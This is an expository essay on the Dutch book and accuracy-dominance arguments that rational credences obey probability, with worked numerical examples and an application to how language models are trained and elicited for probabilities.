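# Accuracy-based and betting-based foundations for rational belief in artificial agents

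## Degrees of belief, coherence and the two arguments for it

Beliefs come in degrees. A person may be nearly certain that a bridge will hold but only somewhat confident that it will rain, and sorting claims into believed and not believed loses that difference. Philosophers and statisticians therefore represent an agent's confidence in a claim with a number called a credence, which ranges from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

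Probabilism is the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. The older of the two main arguments for it concerns betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces this argument to a passing remark in Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the following decade. The newer argument concerns accuracy. *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), by the philosopher James Joyce, gave it its modern form and set out to defend probabilism without appealing to money or practical success. These writers had human believers in mind, but their arguments now bear on artificial ones too, partly because people ask language models for probabilities, and partly because developers first train a language model by minimising a standard measure of inaccuracy.

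### Credences and coherence

For finitely many claims, the laws of probability reduce to three axioms. No credence is negative. A claim that must be true, such as "it will rain or it will not", has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that an agent's credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and that the agent's credence in a claim can never exceed its credence in anything the claim entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of a person who violates the entailment rule by being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

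The axioms apply most directly to an agent with a credence in every combination of the claims at issue. Real agents have opinions about only a few of these, so it is useful to have a definition that also covers incomplete sets of credences. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, call a list of credences coherent if some probability distribution assigns those numbers to those claims. De Finetti used "coherent" for credences that protect an agent from a certain kind of sure loss. A theorem shows that the two definitions pick out the same credences. Defining coherence in terms of probability means that its connection to sure loss has to be proved and is not assumed in the definition.

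An agent might have credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not. Either credence is acceptable alone, since some probability distribution assigns 0.6 to rain and another assigns 0.5 to no rain. No single distribution assigns both, because the two probabilities must add up to 1 and these add up to 1.1. Coherence is thus a property of a set of credences, and an agent can appear coherent when only some of its credences have been checked.

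### The geometric picture

De Finetti described coherence geometrically. For a given list of claims, each way the world might turn out corresponds to a point with one coordinate per claim, which is 1 if the claim would be true and 0 if it would be false. For the claims "rain" and "no rain", the points are (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it stays dry. A set of credences is also a point in this space, and it is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the outcome points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

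A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a weight, and the probability of a claim is the total weight of the outcomes in which the claim is true. That total equals the weighted average of the claim's values across outcomes, where the value is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Conversely, if an agent's credences are all averages of this kind with the same weights, those weights form a probability distribution over the outcomes that yields the credences.

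For rain and no rain, the weighted averages of (1, 0) and (0, 1) form the straight line between them, which contains every pair of credences that sums to 1. The agent's point, (0.6, 0.5), lies off the line, on the far side from the origin. In the Eliot case, the first claim is that she wrote more than six novels and the second is that she wrote more than five. The possible lists are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0); (1, 0) is impossible because the first claim entails the second. The coherent credences fill the triangle with those three corners. Credences of 0.95 and 0.55 fall outside it, but credences of 0.6 and 0.9 fall inside, since they are the average that puts weight 0.6 on (1, 1), 0.3 on (0, 1) and 0.1 on (0, 0).

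Ten claims with no logical connection to one another have 1,024 possible outcome lists, one for each corner of the cube. The coherent region is then the whole cube, so every set of credences is coherent. Credences can be incoherent only when logic rules out some of the corners.

### Scores and prices

Both arguments for coherence must attach consequences to a credence. The accuracy argument does this with a scoring rule, a function that penalises a credence according to how far it is from the truth.

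The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It penalizes a credence by the square of its difference from the truth value, which is 1 or 0. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it rains and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it does not. For several claims, one adds or averages the penalties. The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it does not.

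The log score is minus the logarithm of the credence in what turned out true. With natural logarithms, a credence of 0.6 in rain gets a penalty of about 0.51 if it rains. If it stays dry, the credence in the truth is 0.4, so the penalty is about 0.92. For confident errors, the log penalty grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches 0, whereas the Brier penalty for a single credence never exceeds 1.

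Both rules are strictly proper, which means that anyone whose credences form a probability distribution expects a lower penalty from reporting those credences than from reporting any others. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone with credence 0.6 in a claim has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.2425 if she reports 0.65. A penalty based on the absolute difference instead of the squared difference rewards exaggeration, because her expected penalty falls from 0.48 for reporting 0.6 to 0.47 for reporting 0.65, and keeps falling to 0.40 for reporting complete certainty.

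*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) distinguishes proper rules, under which an honest report is never worse in expectation than another report, from strictly proper rules, under which the honest report is the only best one. The distinction matters because a rule that gave every forecast the same penalty would be proper but useless for encouraging honest reports.

There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that two such rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Whether one forecaster is more accurate than another therefore often depends on the rule used.

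The betting argument uses prices instead. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that for an agent with credence x in rain, the expected payoff is x times one dollar plus (1 − x) times nothing, which is x dollars. This is also the ticket's fair price, at which the agent sees no advantage in either buying or selling it. In Jeffrey's (2004) example from *Subjective Probability*, a person with probability 0.1 for past life on Mars would think one dollar the right price for a ticket worth ten dollars if there was life there. For the agent in the rain example, the fair prices of one-dollar tickets on rain and on no rain are 60 cents and 50 cents. This all assumes that the agent cares only about money and values each extra dollar as much as the last, an idealisation that works tolerably for small stakes.

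### The two arguments

The betting argument starts from a theorem about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. An agent with incoherent credences will regard every bet in some Dutch book as fair, while an agent with coherent credences will never do so for a finite set of bets. The argument's other premise is that it is a defect in an agent to count a package that is certain to lose as fair, and its conclusion is that rational credences are coherent.

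The accuracy argument rests on a theorem about continuous, strictly proper scoring rules. Under any such rule, every incoherent set of credences is accuracy-dominated, meaning that some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome, while no coherent set is dominated in this way. The argument's other premise is that a rational believer aims at the truth and should not hold credences when others are certain to be closer to it. The conclusion is that rational credences are coherent.

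### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Neither theorem implies that coherent agents are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who assigns probability 1 to all stock prices rising by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent but almost certainly wrong. In the geometric picture, the forecaster's probabilities lie at one of the corners.

An incoherent agent can do better than a coherent one. Someone certain of rain has credences (1, 0), which are coherent. On a dry day they incur a total Brier penalty of 2, the worst possible, against 0.61 for the incoherent agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5. This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees that some coherent credences beat the incoherent agent's whether or not it rains, though most do not.

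Calibration is a third property that is easily confused with the other two. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that claims given 70% come true about 70% of the time. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated but doesn't help residents decide which days to carry an umbrella. Joyce rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy, along with an earlier attempt to base probabilism on it.

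Calibration does not require coherence either. Suppose that on half of all days a forecaster gives rain a probability of 60% and no rain 50%, and it rains on 60% of those days. On the other days the forecaster gives rain 40% and no rain 50%, and it rains on 40% of them. The 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, and the 40% forecasts come true 40% of the time. The 50% forecasts are all of no rain, which occurs on 40% of the first group of days and 60% of the second, or 50% overall. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated, but incoherent every day, because the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 110% or 90% instead of 100%.

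Researchers must wait for outcomes to measure accuracy or calibration, but they can test coherence immediately, even on questions about the distant future. As Andrews and Sarkar stress, coherence depends only on the stated probabilities and the logical relations among the claims.

### Two questions about incoherence

The normative question is what, if anything, makes incoherence irrational. In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams raises a version of this question for consistency in general. He asks whether we must accept the authority of logic as a brute fact or can explain it by goals we already understand, such as having true beliefs. Joyce distinguishes prudential reasons for a belief, which concern its effects on the believer's happiness, from epistemic reasons, which concern its accuracy. He objects to the betting argument because the threat of losing money supplies only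 a prudential reason.

The predictive question is whether training will remove incoherence from an artificial agent. This is a question about causes, so an argument may succeed as an account of rationality but fail to predict the effects of training, or the reverse. If the accuracy argument is sound, every incoherent set of credences is defective and better credences exist. But a given training procedure may not find them, since it may never compare the agent's credence in rain with its credence in no rain. Conversely, suppose the betting argument fails as an account of rationality, because an agent can always decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. An agent that learns in a market full of clever bookmakers may still become coherent, because it loses money there when its credences are incoherent.

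The predictive question is still open. Andrews and Sarkar found incoherence in the forecasts of all fifteen language models they tested. They think the problem can be fixed, though perhaps only with different training methods.

### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text and compute its log score at every position, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the average score. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that, in general, minimising the average log score is maximum likelihood estimation, and that the expected score is lowest exactly when the model's probabilities match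 the true conditional ones. For a language model, those are the probabilities with which each token follows each context in the kind of text it is trained on.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model writes complete answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Often the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so no scoring rule is involved. Forecasting is an exception. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a model that searches news articles and then states a probability for each outcome of an event. The main part of its reward was the negative of its Brier score once the outcome was known. That reward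 is calculated separately for each question and has no term for consistency between the model's answers to logically related questions.

Pretraining scores a model's next-token probabilities, which sum to 1 by construction. The probabilities that users see are text the model generates. If a model outputs "60%" when asked for the chance of rain, nothing in the network's design forces that figure to agree with the one it would output in another conversation for the chance of no rain. Two users who ask these questions separately could receive 0.6 and 0.5, and neither would see the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar therefore treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any deeper sense. The coherence of these responses depends heavily on elicitation, the procedure for obtaining the number, including the question's wording and whether related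 questions share a conversation.

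## The betting argument for coherence

Suppose an agent buys and sells bets at prices set by its credences. If it has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent spends $1.10 to get a dollar back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. An agent can also be made to lose money if its credences add up to less than 1. With credences of 0.4 and 0.5, it will sell the two tickets for 90 cents in total and then have to pay out a dollar.

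Ramsey remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against an incoherent agent. De Finetti, working independently, went further in 1937 and identified degrees of belief with betting prices. In his survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek traces the term "Dutch book" in print to a 1955 paper by Lehman, who took it from bookmakers' slang.

If an agent has credence q in a claim, each bet on it in the argument costs q × S, where S is the stake, and returns S if the claim is true. The agent's net gain is S × (1 − q) if the claim is true and S × (0 − q) if it is false, which is the stake times the truth value minus the credence, or S × (truth value − q). A negative stake means that the agent sells the bet. The standard argument assumes that the agent will buy and sell at the same price, but theories of imprecise belief drop this assumption.

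### The theorem and its converse

According to the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's credences are incoherent, some finite set of bets priced at those credences will together lose the agent money in every possible outcome. The proof uses the geometric picture, in which the coherent credences are the weighted averages of the outcome points. These averages form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

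Suppose an agent's credences c lie outside this region, and let c* be the coherent point nearest to c. Draw the plane through c* at right angles to the line from c* to c. No coherent point lies on the same side of this plane as c. If one did, a short step from c* towards it would reach a coherent point closer to c, contradicting the choice of c*. The plane therefore separates the agent's credences from every possible outcome.

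The stakes are the plane's coefficients. In the proof in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), the stake on each claim is the agent's credence in it minus the corresponding coordinate of c*. The agent's gain in an outcome w is the sum, over the claims, of the stake times (truth value − credence). Because every outcome w lies on the plane or beyond it, the agent always loses at least the squared distance from c to c*.

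For the credences (0.6, 0.5), the nearest coherent point is (0.55, 0.45). The stake on each claim is the difference, 0.05, so the agent buys two tickets that each pay 5 cents if their claim is true. Together they cost 5.5 cents, and exactly one pays out, so the agent loses half a cent. Multiplying the stakes by twenty gives the original pair of one-dollar tickets and the loss of 10 cents.

The same recipe shows when the agent must sell. Suppose its credence is 0.95 that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and 0.55 that she wrote more than five. The nearest coherent point is (0.75, 0.75), so the stakes are 0.2 and −0.2. With the stakes scaled up to one-dollar tickets, the agent buys the first ticket for 95 cents and sells the second for 55 cents, a net outlay of 40 cents. It loses that 40 cents if she wrote more than six novels, because the payments on the two tickets cancel, or if she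 wrote five or fewer, because neither ticket pays. If she wrote exactly six, only the second ticket pays, so the agent owes a further dollar.

John Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the credences are coherent, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every outcome. Averaging the agent's gains over the outcomes, with the weights that yield its credences, gives exactly zero whatever the stakes, so the gains cannot all be negative.

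The argument fails without the converse, which presentations often leave out. If coherent agents were also open to sure losses, avoiding such losses would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek illustrates this by noting that people who break the laws of probability will all eventually die, but so will people who obey them. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), Kemeny complained that writers on inductive probability had laid down their axioms without justification, and he tried to justify them using the idea of a fair bet.

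### From the theorem to a norm

The theorem is about prices, so a conclusion about rational belief requires three further premises. The first is that credences determine fair prices. The second, the package principle, is that bets that are individually fair remain fair when combined. The third is that being open to a sure loss is a defect in the agent.

The last premise depends on the kind of loss. A bookmaker who knew tomorrow's weather could take money from anyone, coherent or not, but the agent would lose only because of how the weather turned out. A Dutch book requires no such knowledge. Hájek notes that the bookmaker could even be a fool or a benefactor who offered the losing bets by accident. Anyone, including the agent, can work out the loss from the agent's credences and the logic of the claims, so defenders of the argument blame the loss on a fault in the agent rather than on bad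 luck or missing information.

Even so, an agent can reasonably accept a bet that is certain to lose. Water is H₂O, and on a common philosophical view it could not have been anything else. Someone who has never studied chemistry may reasonably be 95% confident that water is H₂O and sell a one-dollar ticket on it for 95 cents. They lose 5 cents in every genuinely possible situation, but only because they don't know the chemistry. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a test that excludes such cases. She counts an agent as incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved, just as a set of sentences is logically inconsistent when no interpretation makes them all true. The rain tickets lose under every interpretation, because "it will rain" and "it will not rain" have opposite truth values whatever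 "rain" means. The seller of the water ticket would make money if "water" meant something that isn't H₂O.

### Money pumps

A closely related argument concerns preferences instead of beliefs. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a candidate in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the candidate has the original offer again but is $60 poorer, and the same preferences would lead them to repeat the cycle.

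Gustafsson defines a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality as one that describes a possible situation in which anyone who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, ends up paying for what they could have kept for free, despite knowing from the start which offers would come. Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, points out that the betting argument has the same structure. Both arguments start with attitudes that make each transaction acceptable, show that the transactions together leave the agent worse off than an available alternative, and conclude that the attitudes are at fault. They differ in timing, since the agent can buy both rain tickets at once, while the candidate trades in sequence and can look ahead.

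A candidate with foresight can avoid the dean's simple scheme. They can predict that, once they hold the associate contract, they will pay to return to the full professorship. Accepting the associate contract would therefore leave them with their original job minus a fee, and they prefer the assistant professorship to that. So they stop after the first change, having paid only for a job they preferred to the original.

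Gustafsson answers with a scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for $20, with no further offers. If they decline, he will offer the associate contract, and if they decline that too, the assistant contract. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last step they would take the assistant contract, since they prefer it to the full professorship. At the second step they would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So the first choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, and they prefer the full professorship even after the fee. They pay $20 for a job they could have kept for free by declining all three offers.

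Paying at the outset looks sensible given what the candidate expects to do later. Gustafsson agrees, but replies that he is criticizing the cyclic preferences that make it sensible. He also uses arguments of this kind to defend three of the four axioms behind expected utility theory, which says that a rational agent ranks options by their probability-weighted value. For the fourth axiom, continuity, he finds something close to a money pump.

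### Refusing to bet

Most people never meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and an agent that did meet one could decline to bet. Hájek compares the betting argument to advice never to visit Venice because one might die painfully there. A bad outcome should influence a decision according to how likely it is, so its possibility alone is a poor guide to action.

One reply is to consider agents who cannot refuse bets. In De Finetti's version of the argument, the agent must post a price for every claim, and an opponent then chooses the stakes, including whether the agent buys or sells. The opponent can guarantee that the agent loses money exactly when the prices are incoherent. Posting incoherent prices is therefore a mistake for an agent who is in that position and wants only money.

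A wise betting price for a claim may differ from a reasonable credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books describes an agent who must price a claim that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. If she posts 0.5, a skilled opponent can make her lose for certain, whereas if she posts 0 or 1, she might lose nothing. Yet 0.5 seems to reflect her evidence better than 0 or 1, so she has a reason to post a price that doesn't match her credence.

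The betting argument faces another difficulty if credences only make the corresponding bets likely. Pettigrew imagines an agent that assigns a credence of 1/1,001 to each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is true. These credences add up to slightly less than 1, and exploiting them requires a bet on every claim. If each credence has an independent 99% chance of producing the corresponding bet, the agent makes all 1,000 bets less than once in 20,000 attempts. A loss that rare is weak evidence of irrationality, and Pettigrew adds that the fault might lie in the agent's tendency to bet on its credences rather than in the credences themselves.

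As a warning about losing money, then, the argument is only as strong as the threat from actual bettors. Most of its modern defenders accept this and treat the bets as a test of how the agent values things. On their view, an agent can't escape the argument by refusing to bet. If it declines to pay $1.10 for the two rain tickets, it keeps its money, but its credences still imply prices of 60 and 50 cents. Its refusal conflicts with those prices, provided that the value of the pair should equal their sum.

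### Do fair bets stay fair together?

That proviso is the package principle, and it is false for many people and many bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for the bus. He might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not all four on both, because he would have to walk home if he lost. He would pay less for the two bets together than the sum of what he would pay for each alone, yet there is nothing wrong with his beliefs. Bets can also interfere with one another directly. Hájek describes someone who is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but who knows that she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet lowers the value of the second.

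Critics also charge that the principle assumes what the argument sets out to prove. If two claims cannot both be true, a pair of tickets, one on each claim, pays exactly what a single ticket on "one or the other" pays. Suppose that credences are ticket prices, that the value of a pair is the sum of the two prices, and that the agent values identical payoffs identically. Then the credence in "one or the other" must be the sum of the two credences, which is the additivity axiom, derived without a bookmaker.

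Defenders usually reply by restricting the bets. De Finetti kept the stakes small, so that each dollar would be worth roughly the same to the bettor, although Ramsey had already observed that people may not bother with small bets. A more thorough remedy is to pay the prizes in utility, which by definition measures how much the agent values an outcome. But the usual way to define utility starts with an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, and proves that such an agent acts as if it had both utilities and coherent probabilities. Hájek notes that this proof would already be an argument for probabilism, which would make the Dutch book argument redundant.

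The principle that a package is worth the sum of its parts still seems to deserve some weight when restricted to ordinary goods that don't interfere with each other. Someone who would pay 60 cents for an apple and 50 cents for a newspaper will normally pay $1.10 for both. This is a fact about how they value goods, and accepting it doesn't require probability theory. The principle is much less plausible for infinite packages. In a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that Hájek reports, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may eat any number of them, but she must leave the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth eating whatever else she eats, yet eating them all is a disaster. This is one reason to state the theorem and its converse for finite sets of bets.

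Brian Hedden pointed out that pricing the single bet at 60 cents also assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. The price comes from the rule of expected value, which weights each payoff by its probability. In its standard form, the rule gives the no-rain case a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, although this agent's credence in no rain is 0.5.

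The sure loss depends on this assumption. Suppose the agent instead weights its net gain in each case by its actual credence in that case. Buying the rain ticket at price x is then worth 0.6 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, which is zero when x is 6/11 of a dollar, or about 55 cents. The same calculation puts the other ticket at 5/11 of a dollar, or about 45 cents. The two prices add up to a dollar, so the sure loss disappears. But if the agent first values the ticket, at 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, and then compares that value with the price, the fair price is 60 cents again. The two methods always agree for a coherent agent.

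### Sure gains

An agent will either buy or sell at a price it considers fair, so any Dutch book can be reversed. The agent with credences 0.6 and 0.5 would also consider it fair to sell the two tickets for $1.10, pay out one dollar and keep 10 cents. Every incoherent agent has a set of fair bets that it is certain to win, which Hájek called a "Czech book", and the converse theorem shows that coherent agents have none. The possibility of a sure gain therefore seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

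Hájek's own repair is to consider all the bets that an agent should accept, favourable as well as fair. This breaks the symmetry between sure gains and sure losses. A coherent agent with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 should buy the two tickets at 40 cents each, and will make 20 cents whatever happens. It should also agree to sell them at 60 and 50 cents, the deal that gave the incoherent agent its sure gain. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, but the bets they should accept never guarantee a loss. Bets that are each fair or favourable by coherent credences have a combined expected gain of zero or more, so together they cannot lose money in every outcome.

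The repair removes the apparent advantage of incoherence, but it does not show that an incoherent agent will do badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent surrounded by people who always offer it the winning side could profit from its incoherence. For the case against incoherence to hold there too, it has to rest on something other than expected monetary gains and losses.

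### Inconsistent valuations

Joyce objects that the betting argument supplies only a prudential reason for coherence. Hájek borrows a more extreme example from David Christensen, in which Bayesian Thought Police torture anyone who violates the laws of probability. Their victims would have an excellent reason to become coherent, but it would have nothing to do with whether their beliefs were well formed.

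The usual reply goes back to Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of an incoherent person "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The two rain tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, but the agent values them at $1.10 when they are described as separate tickets and at a dollar when they are described as a guaranteed dollar. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookmaker who makes the same kind of error with contracts that pay in gold. If he values separate contracts on two outcomes at an ounce each, coherence requires him to put a value of two ounces on a single contract that pays exactly what the pair would. Brad Armendt calls this fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving one thing two different values. On this reading, the sure loss only illustrates the fault, which exists even if nobody ever bets.

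The reading fits additivity better than it fits the other axioms. Someone who is 90% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, because they haven't heard that mathematicians have proved it, breaks the rule that necessary truths have credence 1, but they need not have valued the same thing in two different ways. Even with the rain tickets, the charge of inconsistency relies on the package principle. Those who reject that principle deny that being willing to buy each ticket commits anyone to a price for the pair.

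Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that the fault in incoherent beliefs is not inconsistent valuation. He imagines agents who have beliefs but no preferences. If such an agent were more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, its beliefs would surely be flawed, but the flaw could not be a conflict among preferences. De Finetti would have rejected the example, because he defined degrees of belief through betting preferences. Christensen regards that definition as a relic of operationalism, the doctrine that a quantity is nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, defends de Finetti, arguing that the familiar objections overlook central aspects of his philosophy and are largely unfounded.

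Christensen's alternative, which he calls depragmatized, keeps the bets but changes their connection to belief. He suggests that a credence of two-thirds "sanctions as fair" a bet at two-to-one odds, meaning that, other things being equal, the agent ought to judge the bet fair, even if it hates gambling or has no use for money. If anyone can work out in advance how to exploit a set of odds for a certain profit, something is wrong with the odds, and also with any single set of beliefs that sanctions them all. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability and says it is not a knock-down proof.

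He later responded to the bus fare problem by limiting the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, and then extending the verdict on their beliefs to everyone else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this extension. The simple agent's beliefs and preferences together sanction the losing bets, so the argument has not shown that the same beliefs would be defective in an agent with different preferences.

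Pettigrew argues against the idea that credences sanction bets. If incoherent credences required an agent to accept the losing bets, the argument would undermine itself, because an agent whose credences have been shown to be irrational ought to correct them, not act on them. If each credence instead gives only a reason that other considerations can outweigh, several such reasons can together recommend a losing combination of bets without any irrationality. For example, a belief that a car is two years old is some reason to buy it for £5,000, and a belief that it has done 200,000 miles is some reason to sell it for £500. Acting on each belief in turn would cost £4,500, but it is reasonable to hold both.

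The comparison with the car is imperfect. Someone who considers both facts about the car can settle on a single price without changing either belief. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 will still have two values for the pair of tickets, however long it considers both, until it revises a credence or stops pricing tickets by its credences. The betting argument is convincing for agents that price tickets by their credences and add up the prices. For an agent whose beliefs have no such connection to its choices, the argument is at best an analogy. Christensen mentioned in a footnote an unpublished manuscript by Joyce that reached the same conclusion without bets, by measuring how close a set of credences comes to the truth.

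## The accuracy argument for coherence

Joyce's argument starts from Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guessing a number and estimating it. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats wants to be exactly right, so a guess of two is as wrong if he gets three as it is if he gets ten. Someone who estimates the number only wants to be close, and an estimate of 3.27 hits may be the best way to avoid a large error even though it can't be exactly right. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.6 in rain can't equal either value, so its accuracy depends on how close it is to the actual one.

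Joyce holds that rational believers try to have credences that are as accurate, in their best judgment, as any they could adopt. He compares them to the miser in a game devised by de Finetti and Leonard Savage. The miser receives a dollar for announcing a number for each of several claims, and pays back the average Brier penalty once she learns which claims are true. If she announces 0.6 for rain and 0.2 for no rain, she pays back 10 cents if it rains and 50 cents if it does not. Announcing 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved her a penny either way. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent announcement, there is another that would cost her less whichever claims turn out to be true.

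Joyce's "accuracy miser" minimises inaccuracy instead of financial loss. De Finetti and Savage had to show that the miser's announcements match her credences, and for that they assumed that she maximises her expected winnings. Joyce does not need this assumption because he scores the credences themselves. But he has to show that his penalty measures inaccuracy, since a believer has no reason to care about it otherwise, while a miser wants to avoid any fine. Much of the debate about the argument concerns which penalties measure inaccuracy.

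### The nearest coherent credences

The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a total Brier penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, have penalties of 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 and 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605. Both penalties are lower by 0.005, which is also the squared distance between the two sets of credences, 0.05² + 0.05².

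The match is no accident. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the agent's credences to the point that represents the actual outcome. As in the proof of the Dutch book theorem, let c be an incoherent set of credences, c* the nearest coherent set, and w any possible outcome. Since w lies on or beyond the plane used in that proof, the angle at c* between the line to c and the line to w is at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Therefore

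|w − c|² ≥ |w − c*|² + |c − c*|².

The penalty for c is at least the penalty for c* plus the squared distance between c and c*. That distance is greater than zero because c is incoherent, so c* has a lower penalty in every outcome.

In the rain example, both outcomes lie on a line with c*, so the angle is 90 degrees and the improvement is the same whether or not it rains. In other cases, the improvement can differ between outcomes. For the credences of 0.95 and 0.55 about George Eliot's novels, the nearest coherent point is (0.75, 0.75), at a squared distance of 0.08.

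| Outcome | Penalty for (0.95, 0.55) | Penalty for (0.75, 0.75) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than six novels | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Exactly six | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| Five or fewer | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

Other coherent credences can dominate too. Predd and colleagues show that credences of 0.6 and 0.9 beat 0.95 and 0.55 in all three outcomes. The range is narrower in the rain example, where coherent credences dominate only if the credence in rain is between about 0.547 and 0.552.

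### The theorem for other scores

Predd and colleagues proved the general result for an agent with credences in finitely many claims. They assume that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each claim, a property known as additivity. They also assume that each of these penalties is strictly proper, and continuous in the sense that it never jumps when a credence changes slightly. The theorem has two parts:

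- For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every outcome.
- For a coherent set of credences, no other set has a penalty at least as low in every outcome.

The second part follows from strict propriety. If the possible outcomes are weighted by a coherent set of credences, every other set has a higher average penalty than that one. Every other set must therefore have a higher penalty in at least one outcome.

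The proof of the first part again finds the nearest coherent point, but the measure of distance now depends on the score. Each strictly proper score corresponds to a strictly convex curve, which lies above all its tangents. Apart from a constant, the penalty for a credence is the height, at the truth value, of the curve above the tangent drawn at that credence. This height is called a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is the squared distance, and the inequality above still holds for other Bregman divergences.

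For example, suppose that the log score applies to each claim separately, so that the penalty for a credence x is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain has a total penalty of about 1.204 if it rains and 1.609 if it does not. The nearest coherent point is now about (0.5505, 0.4495), and its total penalty is about 0.01 lower in both cases.

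This score needs to cover the false claim as well as the true one. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, points out that a log score that depends only on the credence in the outcome that occurred is not strictly proper once incoherent credences are allowed. An agent could avoid any penalty by giving every claim credence 1. The pretraining loss for language models has the same form and avoids this problem only because next-token probabilities sum to 1.

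### From the theorem to a norm

The remaining premise is that a set of credences is irrational if some other set is certain to be more accurate. Richard Pettigrew, whose book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016) is the fullest defence of this approach, holds that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good and that every rule of rational belief promotes it. He and others have given accuracy arguments for other rules, including rules for updating on evidence.

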